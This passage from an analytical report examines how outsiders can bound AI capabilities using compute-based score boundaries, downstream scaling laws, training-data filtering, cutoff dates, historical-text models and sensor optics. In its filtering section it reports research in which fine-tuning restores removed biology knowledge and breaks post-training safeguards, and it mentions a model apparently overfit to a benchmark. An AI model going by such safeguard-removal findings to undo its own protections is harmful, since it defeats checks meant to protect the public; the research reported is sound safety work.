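Zhang and colleagues use quantile regression to put this curve at the 98th percentile of the models, rather than through the middle as ordinary regression would. The method chooses the curve with the smallest total penalty. A model that scores r above the curve adds 0.98 × r to the penalty, and one that scores r below it adds only 0.02 × r. Suppose 100 models have the same compute and five of them are above the curve. Raising the curve by a tiny amount h removes 5 × 0.98h = 4.9h from the penalty and adds 95 × 0.02h = 1.9h, so the curve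 moves up. When only two models are above it, both amounts are 1.96h, and the curve stops there.

The highest score at each level of compute is an unreliable guide, partly because it depends on how many models were tried. If 2% of models exceed some level, a group of 10 has an 18% chance of containing one that does, while a group of 600 almost certainly contains several. Single high scores can also be misleading. One version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next-best version scored 8%. The researchers did not investigate why, but they mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked questions as possible causes of such results.

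These are good reasons for a developer to use the boundary to estimate what a training budget will probably buy, but weaker reasons for a regulator to use it to rule out a danger. The boundary is a prediction about strong models, not an upper bound on all models. About 20 out of 1,000 models will be above it, and someone looking for a capable model to misuse needs only one.

| Benchmark | Task | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Fit to later models |
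|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Some drift |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest competition problems in MATH | 53.9% | Most drift |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

The 8-billion-parameter example took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so its boundaries would be slightly lower than these. It has the same size and number of training tokens as Meta's Llama 3-8B, and 633 models on the leaderboard were built from that model. An outsider therefore has plenty of evidence about what post-training can do with this much compute, but much of it comes from a single pretraining run.

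The whole collection contains thousands of models, but only 26 base models had ten or more descendants in any one period of the study. A new base model with much better training data could put most of its descendants above the boundary at once. Zhang and colleagues accept that a new kind of training method or architecture could raise the boundary, and advise refitting it when that happens. Refitting doesn't require testing every model, because a well-chosen subset gives nearly the same curve with about 20% of the computation.

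### How the boundary did on later models

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the other three lasted three months each. They fitted the boundary to one period and counted how many of the next period's models were below it, using only the range of compute that both periods covered.

On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of models scoring below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin allows as many as 4% of models to score above the boundary, twice the intended 2%. An outsider also cannot tell from this share how far above the boundary the exceptions scored.

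The curve's error averaged 2.2 points over all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. Measured by the penalty that the method minimises, the curve did about 21% better than the flat line on later models. So compute helps predict what strong models will score, but by less than the phrase "scaling law" might suggest.

A test on the next three months is too short to show how long a boundary lasts, but the 2,400 extra models run up to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. On most tasks, their best scores were still below the old boundary. The main exceptions were on MATH Level 5, where the newer models with the most compute scored well above it.

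The way the leaderboard runs its tests may explain part of the pattern. The four stable benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the leaderboard scores them by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the available answers, so the model cannot reason in writing first. On IFEval and MATH Level 5, the model writes out a response. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from training models to reason at length, and a test that allows only an immediate answer will miss most of that progress. The 42% boundary on GPQA therefore applies to immediate answers. It is well below what o1 scored when it could reason in writing, so an outsider should not treat it as a ceiling on what a model can do at its best.

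Post-training also affects some benchmarks more than others. Base models are already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so the boundary on those two depends on post-training methods, which change quickly. Closed frontier models show the same difference. Zhang and colleagues found that more compute went with higher scores on GPQA, but found no such pattern on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of a well-known mathematics competition.

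Leaked test questions could make models' progress in mathematics look faster than it is. Models released after a 2025 competition did better on its questions than their scores on an older set of problems would predict, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.15, with 90 models). This is weak evidence against a large effect and does not rule out a modest one.

### Small models improved faster than the boundary moved

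Zhang and colleagues also fitted a boundary using parameter count and release date instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the score that only 2% exceed rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest models in the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. (These are values at the two ends of a fitted trend, where such fits are least certain.)

On MMLU-Pro, the boundary for a given compute hardly moved while the boundary for a given size more than tripled, because later models of the same size were trained with much more compute. Meta trained Llama 2-13B on 2 trillion tokens in 2023, which took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Two years later, Alibaba trained the slightly larger Qwen3-14B on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 20 times as much. Scores for models of this size could therefore rise even on benchmarks where the boundary for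 a given compute did not change.

On mathematics, small models received more compute, and the boundary at high compute also rose. The original boundary was 54% at 10²⁴ FLOP, and increasing compute to 3 × 10²⁴ would probably not have been enough to reach 94% without better post-training.

A ceiling based on parameter count therefore tends to become outdated sooner than one based on compute, because developers can train models of the same size on more data. How soon depends on the ability being tested. On MATH Level 5, many models with more than 13 billion parameters score below the best smaller model of their time. This is less common on MMLU-Pro, which requires a lot of knowledge and where larger models keep a clear advantage. That fits the earlier evidence from factual recall, and it makes the Densing Law a poor guide to MMLU-Pro scores.

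### Tasks that do not follow a smooth trend

The studies so far used popular benchmarks on which scores mostly rise with scale, but scores on many other tasks are less predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed earlier experiments on 46 tasks and found that on 18 of them (39%), performance followed a simple curve as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or did not change.

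Results also depended on the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance followed a clean curve in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's. The two groups had set up the test differently, including how many answer choices they gave. The text used to measure loss could also change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared two training datasets by how well models did on a question-answering task at a given loss. One dataset looked better when they measured loss on web pages, and the other looked better when they measured it on computer programs. This is another reason to be cautious about the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic measured on their own code.

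The models behind the 39% figure had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the smaller ones were close to guessing on many of the tasks, so there was little trend to find. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of all abilities that are predictable. But an outsider worried about a new and dangerous ability often faces the same problem, because few existing models can do the task at all.

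Sudden jumps worry people most, because when every model so far has failed a task, it seems impossible to predict which later one will succeed. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were near chance in smaller models and much better in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps came largely from the way researchers scored the answers. If a task requires an exact answer five tokens long, and the model's perplexity on those tokens is P, it gets the whole answer right with a probability of roughly P⁻⁵. As perplexity falls smoothly from 2 to 1.2 to 1.05, that probability rises from 3% to 40% to 78%. A score that gave credit for each correct token would have shown steady progress.

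This explains some of the jumps, but apparently not all. Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some abilities stayed "stubbornly emergent" regardless of the metric, and other work that links sudden improvements to particular levels of pretraining loss.

A third explanation is that the early studies had too few models. With five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth curve looks like a step. Ruan and colleagues tested this on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. With many more models, the steps turned into smooth S-shaped curves. They could often predict where performance would rise sharply by using only models that scored slightly better than chance. They repeated the test with 20 models released after they had published their predictions, and the curves still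 fit.

However, those predictions used the models' scores on other benchmarks. When Ruan and colleagues tried to predict the same jumps from training compute, the errors were much larger. Someone who has only published figures therefore gains little from knowing whether a jump is a true break or a steep curve. If scores on a task rise from 5% to 80% over a tenfold increase in compute, and different model families reach that rise at very different amounts of compute, an outsider still cannot tell whether a particular model comes before or after it. A metric that gives partial credit does not help much either, because a regulator usually wants to know whether the model can complete the task, not how many tokens of the answer it gets right.

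### Averages and developers' own predictions

The 46 tasks came from experiments by Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, who had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from them in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). They selected 17 tasks on which a small model could already beat chance by at least 10 points, and used small training runs to predict the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took 20 times as much compute to train. Their prediction of the average error rate over the 17 tasks was off by 0.05% to 2.9% of the true value, depending on the training data.

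Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, the predicted error rates were off by 26% to 82%. If the true error rate were 30%, a prediction 82% off would be about 55% or 5%. The accuracy of the prediction for the average also depended on which small runs were included. When Gadre and colleagues left out the largest one, that prediction's error rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

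So the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Errors on different tasks partly cancel in an average, much as they do in the pretraining loss. An average is useful for ranking models, and capability indexes depend on this. But questions about danger usually concern one task, such as finding a flaw in a particular kind of software, and a precise average is little help in predicting how well a model will do on that task.

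Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did better on single benchmarks by controlling nearly everything else. At Apple, they carried out 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that accuracy Q followed a simple law:

−log Q = A / C^α

C is the training compute, and the constants A and α differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, Q was first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose α is 0.2 and a model's accuracy is 50%, so that −log Q is 0.69. Ten times the compute divides this by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, giving 0.44, which is an accuracy of 65%.

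A scaling law that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from compute was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and its largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. In a comparison with a two-step method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average. The two-step method was off by more than 4, because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

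These predictions are good, but an outsider could not easily make them. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data mixture and training method fixed, and the law worked only above a minimum scale that varied by task. When they switched to training data containing only web pages, the models did little better than guessing on code and mathematics. The study does not cover mixture-of-experts models or post-training. A developer can meet such conditions by making the small runs itself. An outsider who has only the published compute of one finished model does not know A or α and cannot confidently use another company's values.

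Even developers can predict badly if they do their small runs carelessly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that smooth laws for pretraining loss appear in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after very thorough tuning. They could not estimate the law reliably when they tried 16 combinations of settings such as learning rate at each model size, but their estimate was accurate with 256. When they extended the curves far beyond the data, small differences between samples of runs grew into large differences in the prediction. They also note that models with equal loss have equal abilities only if they learned from the same data, which is almost never true of models from different companies.

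### Compute and release date rise together

A close fit between training compute and performance can mislead, because newer models usually have both more compute and better training methods. One example is the forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, which acknowledges this problem. It plots METR's measurements of task length against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Task length here is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model can complete half the time. Each tenfold increase in compute went with about a fivefold increase in task length, and the fitted line accounted for 73% of the variation.

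The slope in the post, a roughly fivefold increase in task length for each tenfold increase in compute, does not establish that the added compute caused the improvement. Suppose that developers increase compute 4.5-fold a year, and that the length of the tasks their models can do triples each year. A tenfold increase in compute then takes about 18 months, during which task length grows about 5.4-fold. A regression on those models would give roughly the same slope even if compute had contributed nothing and all of the improvement had come from better methods.

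The post contains some evidence that methods matter. Qwen2-72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, but it was released later and could do much longer tasks. Release date also predicted task length better than compute did. With only four GPT models, the fit was closer and the slope fell to 3.2-fold. But four points are very few, and the later models again had both more compute and better methods. Several reasoning models, including o1 and o3, were missing because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. A commenter noted that two reasoning models in the data, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were above the line through the GPT models.

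The paper then extends the line to tasks that would take a person 100 years, and estimates that they would require about 10³⁵ FLOP, far more than anyone could perform in one training run today. That figure would be a lower limit on the compute needed only if the slope measured the effect of compute alone. If better methods account for part of the slope, a later model could do such tasks with less compute.

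To separate the effect of compute from that of release date, one needs models that differ in only one of the two. Zhang and colleagues come close to holding date constant by fitting short periods separately, and Ivanov's formula for the capability index included release date alongside loss to help separate the two effects. Published figures seldom allow this separation at the frontier, because each company releases a few large models a year and rarely states their compute.

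## What does a description of the training data rule out?

The studies that predicted benchmark scores used the make-up of the training text as one of several predictors. People also draw a much stronger conclusion from training data, that a model cannot handle a subject, a language, or events after a certain date if its developer never trained it on them. If this inference were valid, it would set an upper bound on the model's capabilities without a test.

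### When missing data means missing knowledge

A finished model depends only on its training data, its design and some random numbers used in training. Suppose a fact has D equally likely values, and nothing in the data or the design makes one value likelier than another. Then nothing in the model can either, and its chance of naming the right value in one guess is

1 / D

Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people meet this condition. A program drew each person's birth date at random from 67,200 possibilities, so a model that has never read a given person's biography will name the right date about once in 67,200 attempts. Like the limit on storage per file, this limit holds for every architecture and will not become outdated.

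This condition is hard to meet, though, because the data must contain no information about the fact, even indirectly. Random birth dates qualify because they can't be inferred from other facts, but most facts about the world are connected to others that the data may well include. When a developer reports having removed a subject, this usually means only that all or most of the documents about it are gone.

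### Removing a subject from the training text

The best evidence for the inference comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several models from scratch with and without text about dangerous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Another language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which cut 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of the text for a final stage of pretraining. The weaker filter treated the main text the same way, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless, so it removed only 4.96% of that text. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

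The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, against 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately without being shown the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

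The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000. This suggests that the knowledge was missing and not merely hidden, which failed tests alone can't establish.

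The result still covers only one amount of extra training. The 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the models' earlier training data, and each attempt took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not a large amount. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain, and note that WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. In a University of Oxford announcement, Casper made the stronger claim that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment shows only that the model had little basis for acquiring them after the attempts the researchers made.

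A second experiment shows more clearly that the filtered models could still read a technical passage and use what it contained. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models lacked the facts but did well when given the abstract, so the missing data did not limit what they could do with supplied text (or with a search tool that could find it). A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a chosen subject comes up, blocked this use of the abstracts. However, no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

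Later work on a harmless substitute, medicine, suggests that the effect of filtering grows with scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which reduced medical ability as much but harmed other abilities less. Its largest filtered models did only as well on medical text as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. If that ratio held for the earlier example with 8 billion parameters and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, its medical knowledge would match that of a model trained for about four days on one A100 chip. Nobody has shown that it does, since the largest models in the study had 1.8 billion parameters. The ratio also measures only how far a filtered model lags behind an unfiltered one, so the filtered model may still have some medical knowledge.

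In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by reversing the usual training step on medical text, so that the model got worse at predicting it, while training normally on everything else. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as one trained with filtering alone. The description "never trained on medical text" would therefore be true of the filtered model and, taken literally, false of the *DETER* model, even though the *DETER* model has less medical knowledge.

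Developers of biological models have also left out training data as a safeguard. The training data of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Researchers later tested whether further training could make up for the missing data, and concluded that leaving out data is not a dependable safeguard on its own once other people can train the model.

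Filtering seems less effective at preventing unwanted behaviour than at keeping out knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They hypothesise that this is because technical facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any particular knowledge. This hypothesis fits both sets of results.

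### What a filter leaves behind

When a developer says, even sincerely, that X is absent from the training data, it usually means that they filtered the data to remove X, and filters miss things. For its language model GPT-2, OpenAI collected about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages and removed the pages that were not in English. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019) reports tests of GPT-2 on translation using BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English and 5 from English into French.

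The researchers were surprised and searched the training text for French. They found about 10 megabytes, or one part in 4,000, much of it presumably quotations and phrases on pages that were otherwise English. Earlier research on learning translation without paired examples had used about 500 times as much French. The translations were bad. A score of 5 is slightly worse than replacing each word from a bilingual word list, and the best method that learned without paired examples then scored 33.5 into English. Still, an outsider who read that OpenAI had removed non-English pages would have been wrong to conclude that GPT-2 had no ability in French.

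GPT-2 is one of several models trained on supposedly English data that contained other languages. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) measured the foreign text in several such datasets. Less than 1% of a dataset might be in other languages, which is within the error rate of good language detectors, but in the larger datasets this came to hundreds of millions of tokens. The more text in a given language a model had seen, the better it did in that language. So part of the skill that seemed to carry over from English was learned directly from unnoticed text in those other languages.

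A filter with a fixed error rate lets through more unwanted text as datasets grow. If one part in 4,000 of the example model's 15 trillion tokens were French, that would be nearly 4 billion tokens, more than half the length of English Wikipedia. The developer could describe the data as 99.97% free of French, but a model trained on it would almost certainly learn some of the language.

Developers rarely give enough detail for an outsider to do this calculation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of duplicates, personal data, sexual content and material "undesirable on integrity grounds", and promises to detect individual harms in future. It does not give the share of text removed or estimate what remained. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the frontier developers that mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had filtered, how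 much, or whether it had worked.

### Facts that no document states

A model might still work out a fact even if a filter caught every statement of it in the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only on distances between known cities and an unnamed city, which the data identified only by a number. The models could then say that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning.

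This is possible because one distance places the unnamed city somewhere on a circle around a known city, a second leaves at most two points where the circles cross, and a third usually settles which is right. The city's identity was not in the text, but the distances given there were enough to determine it. In other experiments, models that saw only the results of single coin flips could report that the coin was biased, and models that saw only inputs and outputs of a function could write down its definition.

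This is a serious problem for the claim that removing statements removes knowledge, although the experiments made inference easier than a real filter would. There were many clues, all pointing to one thing, and the models had already learned a great deal about Paris. Treutlein and colleagues also found such inference unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complicated structures. The models in Deep Ignorance likewise did not reconstruct the missing biology from the rest of science. An outsider can't assume that stronger models would also fail, and no one has a method for determining which facts a given body of text implies.

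A well-known prediction failed for much the same reason. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, and "that information is just not present in any text".

People later gave the example to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained only on text, and it answered that the object would move with the table. OpenAI said the model's training data ended in 2021, so it is unlikely to have learned the answer from discussion of LeCun's remark. Current frontier models can't be used to test the claim, because most of them also learn from images. GPT-3 had also done well on physical reasoning in 2020, when it scored about 83% on PIQA, a test that asks which of two ways of doing an everyday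 physical task would work. Guessing gives 50% and people score about 95%. OpenAI warned that some of the questions might have leaked into the training data.

LeCun may have been right that nobody had written the rule down, but people often write about trays, cups, trolleys and bumped tables, and a model has to get the consequences right to predict such passages well. The example does not refute the broader view that text is a poor way to learn physical skill, since describing what happens to a cup takes much less skill than carrying one.

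### Stated and effective cutoff dates

The most common statement about training data is a cutoff, the date after which the developer collected no more text. It supports one of the better inferences in this area. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites research showing that language models get worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger does not by itself fix this. The inference that the laptop model would not know the football result was based on its cutoff.

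A model is often well informed only up to a date earlier than its stated cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng and colleagues (2024) estimated a model's effective cutoff by finding which monthly version of the same Wikipedia articles it predicted best. The effective cutoff was often earlier than the stated one because new collections of web pages contain many old copies of the same material, and deduplication misses copies that differ slightly. A model with a stated cutoff in December may therefore know the previous year's version of a subject best, and the stated cutoff is weak evidence that it knows anything from the last few months before that date.

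The dangerous error in using a training cutoff to rule things out is to exclude information the model has. Post-training may use newer text than pretraining did, and a developer may state only the earlier date. Training data can also include facts about future events. A model whose data ended in 2020 could name the host of the 2024 Olympics, because the organisers had chosen Paris in 2017. A cutoff is good evidence of what a model lacks only for events that nobody could have known about or guessed beforehand.

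### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have set extreme cutoffs by training models only on historical documents. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens from before 1913, with its later training restricted to vocabulary found in the historical sources. The label "historical" needs checking, since MonadGPT, for example, is a modern model fine-tuned on old text and so has no real cutoff (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026).

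When the training data really does stop at the cutoff, missing knowledge can be obvious. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese language model whose answers were grammatically perfect but entirely wrong. It explained the internet in terms of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade.

Keeping later information out of the training data is hard even when that is the main goal. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to catch anachronisms, but an early version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, with some of the dates wrong. The 13-billion-parameter version also knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later facts can get in when a library records the wrong date for a book, when a modern editor adds an introduction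 or footnotes to an old one, or when modern transcription software inserts them into the text of scanned pages. Levine and colleagues also used two of Anthropic's Claude models in post-training, and they accept that this shaped talkie's behaviour in ways that do not belong to 1930.

Talkie also helps test whether skills carry over to something absent from the training data. The researchers showed such models a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts at each problem in a standard coding test. The models solved some, though far fewer than models trained on the modern web, and larger models solved more. Every correct answer was a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the model was given code that shifts each letter of a message five places, and it wrote the code to undo the shift by changing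 a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues see a hint that the model understands inverse functions, but with 100 attempts and a one-character change, luck is also a reasonable explanation. Still, the lack of computer programs in the training data did not rule out the model writing a correct one.

A historical model can fail for reasons other than the absence of modern subjects from its training data. With the same compute, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books reach only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Levine and colleagues also compared the historical model talkie with a model trained on modern text using the same architecture and compute. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. They suspect that poor transcription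 and a different mix of subjects account for the rest.

### Hassabis's test of a model limited to 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He proposed this as a test of general intelligence at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper. It would also be the hardest test of the inference, because success would show that a model can make a major discovery that nobody had written down when its training data ended.

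Training data that ended in 1911 would not make it impossible for an AI system to derive general relativity. The theory itself would be missing, but much of the material for it had been published. This included special relativity, the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, precise evidence that gravity accelerates different materials equally, Einstein's own early argument linking gravity with acceleration, and the geometry he later needed.

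Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a language model would fail anyway. Observations in 1911 were too scarce for anyone to generalise the theory from them, and its starting assumptions could not be deduced. Someone had to invent them, and Zahavy holds that language models are structurally incapable of doing so. If so, supplying more text from 1911 would not help, because the obstacle is the kind of system rather than its data.

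The attempts so far cannot settle the matter. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experiments along with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. 张 reports that the model mostly failed and imitated the phrasing of old physics books, though it once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the photon. The model was tiny by current standards. A related model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, lists 3.29 billion parameters and notes that the project's standard base model includes some text from after 1900, so if that version had succeeded, the later text might have been the reason.

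The amount of available text will limit a better attempt. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens suits a model of 50 billion parameters. Training it would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the compute of the 8-billion-parameter example. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less text. If such a model failed, it might be because it was generally weak.

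A model can also fail when its training data contains enough information for it to succeed. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, the model learned to imitate the systems but produced a different, wrong law for each one.

### Setting a bound from a data description

Suppose the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model states that it removed all medical text and collected nothing after June 2024. An outsider can then rule out that the model contains a particular patient's blood test result from last week, because the result is newer than the data and can't be worked out from it. The model probably doesn't contain the usual dose of a rare drug either, but that is only a prediction, because some medical text will have got past the filter and the model may have partly memorized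 it.

The statement does not rule out the model calculating how much of a drug remains after three half-lives (one eighth), which takes only arithmetic, or using a pharmacology textbook supplied in its prompt. Someone who has the parameters and a collection of medical papers could also train the model on them, though the missing data would make this more work. The dangerous abilities that worry regulators usually combine some stored facts with a good deal of reasoning and reading. Leaving data out of training can remove the stored facts and make such an ability harder to reach, but it cannot set a limit on the ability as a whole.

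Even to judge which facts the model learned, the outsider would need to know how much relevant text remained after filtering, and whether the same rule covered post-training data and text written by other models. If one in every 100,000 training tokens were medical text that the filter missed, the example model would have read 150 million tokens of medicine, about half of what O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore what their filter had removed.

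## What do sensors and input channels rule out?

Sensors limit what a system can find out about its current surroundings, apart from what it learned from training data. A theorem called the data processing inequality makes this limit exact: no program, including any written in the future, can add information about the world that its input lacks, though it is hard to establish what the input lacks.

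### The data processing inequality

Let Y be a fact about the world, X everything the sensor records, and Z the system's answer. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the average number of bits by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality, as Turgeman and Tirer (2025) explain in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, is

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

The theorem applies when Y can affect Z only through X. Turgeman and Tirer also prove that processing X first, for example by removing noise from a picture, cannot lower the error rate of an ideal classifier. Real classifiers learn from a limited number of examples, and the paper shows that a suitable processing step helps them in a simplified two-class problem. So sharpening a photograph can improve recognition without contradicting the theorem, because the information was already in the original and the classifier was not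 using all of it.

Most systems also have other sources of information about Y. If K stands for prior knowledge and all other inputs, the bound becomes

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; K) + I(Y; X | K)

The first term is what K reveals by itself, and the second is what the sensor adds once the system has K. A black-and-white camera cannot show which of two equally bright balloons is red, but a system that recognizes a banana in the image can still infer that it is probably yellow. Prior knowledge can contribute a great deal. In May 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander gave OpenAI's o3 a photograph of some rocks and a made-up flag, and the model correctly placed it near Gorak Shep in Nepal. The photograph recorded only what the rocks looked like, and the model relied on what it had learned about where such rocks occur.

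The bound is easy to calculate when a sensor has few possible readings. If there are N equally likely answers and the input can take only M different values, no system can be right more than M/N of the time. For example, if a sensor reports only which of two doors a visitor used, and the visitor is equally likely to be any of eight people, a system can name the visitor correctly at most 25% of the time. If the system also has a clock, and each person tends to arrive at a certain hour, the 25% limit no longer applies.

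This kind of counting rules out almost nothing for cameras. Singling out one of 8 billion people takes about 33 bits, and a 10-by-10-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades per pixel can hold 800. Most of those bits describe the lighting, the angle of the head and random noise, and nobody knows how many describe the person. Claims that a face is too small to identify are therefore based on optics and experiments.

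### What a lens and a pixel can resolve

Light spreads out slightly as it passes through a lens, so even a perfect lens turns a point into a small disc. This is diffraction. Two points at distance d blur together when they are closer than about

1.22 × λ × d / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light (about 550 nanometres for green) and D is the width of the lens or mirror. A satellite 500 kilometres up, with a mirror 2.4 metres across like the Hubble telescope's, can separate points about 14 centimetres apart. A face is about 16 centimetres wide, so it is little more than one spot, and a sensor with more pixels would only divide that spot more finely. Separating points 4 millimetres apart would take a mirror 84 metres across.

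The factor of 1.22 is a convention, and careful analysis can sometimes distinguish points slightly closer than it implies. The hard limit is λ × d / D, which is 11 centimetres for this satellite. Stripes that repeat at shorter intervals reach the sensor as an even grey, so better software will not recover them from the image.

Pixels impose a second limit. The ground sample distance, a term from aerial photography, is the width of the patch of scene that one pixel covers:

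distance × pixel spacing / focal length

In *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection*, Igene, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) filmed faces with a 600-millimetre lens on a camera whose pixels are 3.2 micrometres apart. At 100 metres, each pixel covers 0.53 millimetres. Diffraction in that lens blurs together points less than about 0.7 millimetres apart, so smaller pixels would add little detail.

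Even this simple arithmetic needs checking. The same paper calculates that a face 1 metre away covers 28,090 by 37,453 pixels, over a billion in total, on a camera that has 32.5 million. The calculation assumes the 600-millimetre setting, but the researchers used 150 millimetres at that distance.

### How many pixels a viewer needs

In 1958 John Johnson, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, published the best-known rules for how much detail a viewer needs. He showed volunteers scale models through night-vision equipment and measured how many pairs of light and dark lines had to fit across an object for them to succeed at each task half the time. They needed about 1 pair to detect that something was there, 4 to recognise its type (a person or a car), and 6.4 to identify it more closely (a man or a woman). A line pair needs two pixels, so the Johnson criteria come to about 2, 8 and 13 pixels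 across the object.

These figures describe average viewers at a 50% success rate, so they are not upper bounds. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch) adds that the original criteria do not reflect current research, which accounts for weather and scene content.

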